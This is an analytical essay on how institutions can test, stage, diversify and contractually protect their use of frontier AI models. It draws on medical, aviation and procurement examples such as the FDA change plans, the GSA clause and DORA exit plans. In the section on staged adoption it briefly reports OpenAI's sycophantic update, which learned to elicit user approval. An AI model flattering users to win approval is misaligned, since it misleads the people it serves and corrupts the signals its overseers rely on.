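Testing, however long it lasts, protects an institution only if it can act on the results. To do that, it needs an old version it can keep using, another supplier it can switch to, or people who can take the work back. Some of the practices that provide these options are supported by good evidence from medicine or aviation. Very little evidence comes from institutions that use frontier models, so the case for several practices is based on reasoning and single incidents.

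### Testing a version before it replaces another

The claims office in the earlier examples could pin its model's version and decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy it would accept. When the supplier announces a successor, the office would run its regression test and switch only if the new version passes.

Agreeing on the right answers takes the most time. Detecting a three-point fall may require about 1,000 forms, which would take 100 hours if two people spent three minutes each on every form. The office also has to keep adding forms, because a set built last year contains no claims under this year's policies.

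This practice would have caught the June 2023 formatting change that stopped programs written by GPT-4 from running, probably on the first day. It would have done little about Anthropic's server faults, which affected pinned versions too. It also would not have protected people using ChatGPT in April 2025, because they could not pin a version.

The evidence that institutions need to test each new version is stronger than the evidence that testing is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their changes and still released faults that users noticed. Nobody appears to have compared institutions that test every version with institutions that switch without testing.

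The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to medical AI. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer submits a plan that lists the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release the update, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can make the listed changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs one. For example, a maker of software that marks growths during a colonoscopy could retrain it for a new type of camera if detection stayed above the minimum set in the plan.

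An office can borrow the most useful part of the FDA's method by setting the pass mark before it sees the new version, but it then has to keep to that mark. The Army limited the M16's rate of fire to 850 rounds a minute, then waived the limit when the rifles could not meet it. The rest of the FDA's method transfers poorly because it depends on the manufacturer controlling the model's training. A company that builds a product on a rented model cannot list the changes its supplier will make next year. No study seems to have tested whether devices updated under these plans are as safe as devices that went through a fresh review.

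### Running the new version beside the old one

In a staged rollout, the new system first handles real cases without anyone acting on its answers. The institution then gives it a small share of the work and increases that share if it performs well. It pays for both systems in the meantime, but staff can compare them by checking only the cases where their answers differ. Suppose the claims office runs both versions on 10,000 forms over ten working days. If only the old version is right on 4% of them and only the new one on 1%, the two disagree on 500 forms, plus a few that both get wrong in different ways. Checking those forms would show that the new version is worse. The check would miss errors that both versions make in the same way.

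Testing a new system on randomly assigned cases has stronger evidence behind it than any other adoption practice. The randomised Swedish breast-screening trial gave health services a sound reason to let AI take over part of the radiologists' work. Few institutions could run a trial that large, but any office can send a random share of its cases to the new system and count the errors in both groups.

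Staged adoption fails if nobody measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update recorded users' approval, which the model had learned to elicit. The US Navy installed its touch-screen controls on only a few ships a year, but kept no records that would have let it compare crews using the old and new consoles. The US Army sent twelve rifles with chromed chambers to Vietnam but collected no useful data from them.

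Hershey would probably have gained most from starting with a single warehouse in the spring, because the faults in its stock records would have delayed far fewer deliveries. But the software was meant to share records across the whole company, so Hershey would have had to build temporary links between the old and new systems.

### Several suppliers behind one interface

A common interface is a layer of software between an institution's programs and its AI suppliers. The programs send every request in one format, and the layer translates it for whichever model the institution has chosen. The institution can then switch suppliers by changing one setting instead of rewriting every program.

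The translation is easier than adjusting the office's prompts and testing each task on the second model. If the office has 40 uses of AI and needs two days for each, it would spend 80 working days preparing for a second supplier, and it would have to repeat some of that work with every new version. Preparing only the five uses it could not go a week without would take ten days. The office also has to avoid features that only one supplier offers, and a government agency needs security approval for each model.

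The Pentagon would have benefited most from this practice before February 2026. It has since cleared eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks. The practice would have helped much less if the June order had covered every American supplier. Carvao describes a subtler limit in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy*. When an agency uses AI to summarise documents or review public comments, a new supplier's model may highlight different points and play down others. Switching suppliers can therefore change the agency's decisions even if it causes no outage.

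A second supplier reduces the risk of losing service, because two suppliers that fail independently are less likely to be down at once than one is alone. The Pentagon's difficulty in leaving its only supplier also supports having a second. Neither point shows how quickly an institution with a prepared alternative can switch. Regular trial switches would provide that evidence at little expense.

### Owning the data, prompts and test sets

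An institution can switch suppliers only if it can take its records, prompts and test cases with it, so it should keep them on its own systems in formats that other software can read. Storage costs little, but someone has to keep the copies current. This practice would have helped the customers who had to move their tests out of OpenAI's testing service. It would have made little difference at Hershey, which owned its data but could not get the new software to use it properly.

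*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House budget office (OMB), requires civilian agencies to define ownership clearly in their contracts, scope licences to avoid lock-in, and make sure that the components they need to run and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary. Suppliers may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent, which also helps keep test questions out of the next model's training.

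Owning its data does not always let an institution switch providers. Toh and Mullins point to a US Navy cloud system that the Navy cannot move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it, though the data may be portable. Similarly, a customer with a fine-tuned model can take its training examples elsewhere but not the model.

### A fallback that people have rehearsed

Suppose a claims office uses a model to sort 1,000 forms a day and has kept three clerks who can each sort 100 a day by hand. If the model becomes unavailable, the clerks can handle only 300 of the day's forms, and the backlog grows by 700 a day. The office therefore needs to decide beforehand which 300 matter most. Rehearsing one day each quarter takes 12 days of clerk time a year and produces 1,200 hand-sorted forms, which the office can compare with the model's answers and add to its test set.

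A fallback can fail if the people who need it have not practiced using it. The John S. McCain had a working steering station at the stern, but using it added to the confusion because the crew did not understand how control moved between stations.

Aviation offers some of the best evidence about which skills need rehearsal. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an office should prioritise rehearsing judgement, such as spotting an unusual claim, over routine sorting.

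A rehearsed fallback helps most when an institution suddenly loses access to a model it relies on, as would have happened if the June 2026 shutdown had hit an established model. It does not help when a model keeps working but slowly gets worse, because nobody knows it is time to switch.

### Independent assurance

Independent testers don't answer to the supplier or to the office that wants the system, so they can choose their own tasks and report a failure without losing a sale or missing a deadline. Hegseth expected to save money by shrinking the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which suggests that independent testers are also expensive.

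The independence of security assessments is easy to weaken. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), a ProPublica article, reports that cloud suppliers pay the outside assessors who verify their security claims for the government. FedRAMP, the small federal programme that oversees this work, was an early target of the Trump administration's cost-cutting.

Rules can also leave testers without clear instructions. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no direction for each document and decision. The rules covered cybersecurity well but gave little or no direction on tracing which model a system uses, deciding when to retrain it and dealing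 with performance that drifts. Other Pentagon guidance fills some of these gaps, but staff have to find and interpret it themselves. The study examined documents, so it cannot show how real programmes cope.

When the Army first changed the M16's powder, its own engineers did not measure the rifle's rate of fire. Independent testers might have done so. But no such test protects an institution from an unannounced update to an AI system after the test.

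### Notice and exit terms in contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the US government, issued a standard contract clause for language models in September 2026. It took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from the agency's normal regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the clause's structure, because a customer can know when a model will disappear without knowing whether the replacement works.

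| What happens | What the contractor must do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor replaces or withdraws a model | Offer access to both old and new models for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Requires only "reasonable efforts" |
| A change makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards | Explain the change and its known harms within seven days | The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem |
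| Another company retires the model inside the contractor's product | Pass on the notice within five business days | No fixed period for testing the successor |

Agencies may run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it, and can suspend it at any time. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government dropped an earlier condition that a suspension would end once the contractor had fixed the problem. If an agency ends an order because the contractor failed to perform, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value.

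When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the agency's data and custom work, including fine-tuned models and search indexes, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information, but an agency that does not collect these materials first would have to rebuild them.

The clause would have helped with changes like Anthropic's to Claude Code in spring 2026, although it would not require a supplier to report a fault before finding it, which can take weeks. It would not have helped in June, because a contract cannot make a supplier break a government order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress changes the law, officials can suspend American models with little warning.

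Suppliers objected strongly to the drafts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for every aspect of another company's model, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can answer only for what they control. BSA, a software industry group, made the same point about companies that merely host or operate a model.

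These companies have an interest in lighter duties, but the objection is sound because Palantir cannot stop Anthropic or OpenAI from retiring a model. GSA partly accepted the objection by requiring only notice and best efforts when a third party makes the change. As a result, agencies get the weakest protection when they buy AI through an intermediary, as many do.

Reactions to the final text were more favorable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a significant improvement, though an industry alliance still saw terms that could keep companies out of government work (Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December, so there is no record yet of whether contractors give useful notice or agencies use the time to test.

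Among the older Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memoranda, M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and renewals since then. Its companion, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to have a plan for stopping any high-impact system that performs badly. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, with reasons for any waivers, as the National Law Review summarises.

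The two memoranda seem to have had patchy results. In March 2026, eleven months after they were issued, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to find out what depended on Claude. An inventory of AI uses does not necessarily show whose model each product contains. Both memoranda also exempt national security systems, so they did not cover the Pentagon's classified work. M-25-22 excludes ordinary commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors, and an office can acquire a model through these products without deciding to buy one.

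Financial firms in the European Union have faced stricter rules since January 2025, when the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply. A bank or insurer must have a documented and tested exit plan for each outside technology service that supports a critical function. The plan must identify another supplier or a way to bring the work in-house, and the contract must provide a transition period during which the current supplier keeps serving the firm. Firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts.

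Such a plan would have spared the Pentagon much of its search for replacements in 2026, but making one is hard. When EU supervisors tested the registers with about 1,000 firms in 2024, only 6.5% of the registers passed every data check. Many others failed only a few checks, but even heavily regulated firms evidently struggle to list what they depend on. There seems to be no public evidence that a DORA exit plan has worked in an emergency.

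### Free offers and lost skill

Good contract terms matter less if a customer cannot afford to use them. In the early 2020s, after cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, Microsoft promised the US government $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade. Dudley uses the offer to warn that free products come with costs. Once the free period ended, replacing the upgrade would have been expensive and difficult, so agencies that had installed it had a strong reason to start paying. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined", as quoted in crypto.news' *Three times the US government already failed at tech*.

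AI companies made similar offers in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each let federal agencies use their products for $1 for a year. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's deal, already extended once, was close to ending in October 2026. The new terms give agencies 40% off metered use. They require no minimum purchase, which makes them easier to leave than a fixed subscription.

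The cost of switching determines how much a supplier can charge after a free period. If moving would cost an agency $600,000 and the agency plans two years ahead, the supplier can charge up to $25,000 a month more than an equally good rival before switching saves the agency money. An agency can reduce the supplier's leverage by estimating the cost of leaving before it accepts the offer and by budgeting for the full price from the start. Past purchasing data may mislead the agency, because a year at $1 doesn't show what the next year will cost. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) found that officials at 22 of 24 agencies relied mainly on such data for decisions about cloud services.

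In *From Customer to Hostage*, Mullins (2026) argues that the deeper problem is lost skill, and that the US government has outsourced so much of its technology since the 1970s that it can no longer judge what it buys. Mullins's main example is a logistics system that the Air Force began in 2004 with Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation and cancelled after eight years and $1 billion. The Institute for Defense Analyses investigated and concluded that the deepest cause was that people "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying".

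The same investigators thought it possible that nobody in the world knew how long the system would take or what it would cost. If so, more expert staff might not have saved the project, though they might have started with something smaller. Mullins also cites a 2007 McKinsey study in which the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outsourced technology. That is a correlation, and good management may explain both the banks' performance and their outsourcing choices.

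The argument is still persuasive for AI, because every other practice here needs someone inside the institution to carry it out. A right to test a new model for 30 days is useless to an agency without test cases or anyone who can run them. Such people are expensive to employ and hard to keep. The NAO's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) found a similar gap in the UK, where no single part of government concentrates on helping departments use technology suppliers better, even as their reliance on very large companies for AI grows.

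### Open-weight models as a hedge

An institution that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers could keep using it past a supplier's retirement dates and after an order like the one in June 2026. In July, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter that defended open-weight models partly because they help users avoid lock-in. Many signatories make such models or sell the hardware and cloud services that run them, but their reasoning about lock-in is sound.

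Keeping a backup model ready costs money even when it is idle. If a suitable rented server costs $20 an hour, running it all month costs about $14,600, an excessive amount to spend on a backup for an office that spends $3,000 a month on a commercial model. The office could instead store the model and rent the server for two days each quarter to run its regression tests, which would cost $960 a quarter. The cheaper plan is riskier because many other customers would want the same servers on the day a big supplier failed.

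The office also takes over work that a supplier would normally do, such as fixing security problems. An open-weight model may be weaker than the one it replaces. This matters little for sorting forms, but finding software flaws depends much more on the model's ability, so an open-weight model would have been a poor substitute for Mythos 5 in June.

The choice of model can create a new dependence. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies were building on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They called the trend a security risk, said that removing them later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

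"Years" is a forecast, and it may be too long for a single determined institution. By Michael's account, the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in a little over six months. The forecast is more plausible for thousands of companies that have fine-tuned a model and built it into products, because each would have to find every copy and no supplier could switch the copies off for them.

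A company that adopts an open-weight model to protect itself from its supplier can therefore still lose the right to use that model. Federal contractors already face part of this problem. GSA's clause excuses contractors from passing its foreign-control requirements down to the makers of fully open models, meaning those released with their training data and code as well as their parameters. The exception does not cover models released with only their parameters. A contractor choosing a standby model should check who made it and whether its customers will accept it, as well as how accurate it is. The contractor can then test the model on its own work while its main supplier is still available.
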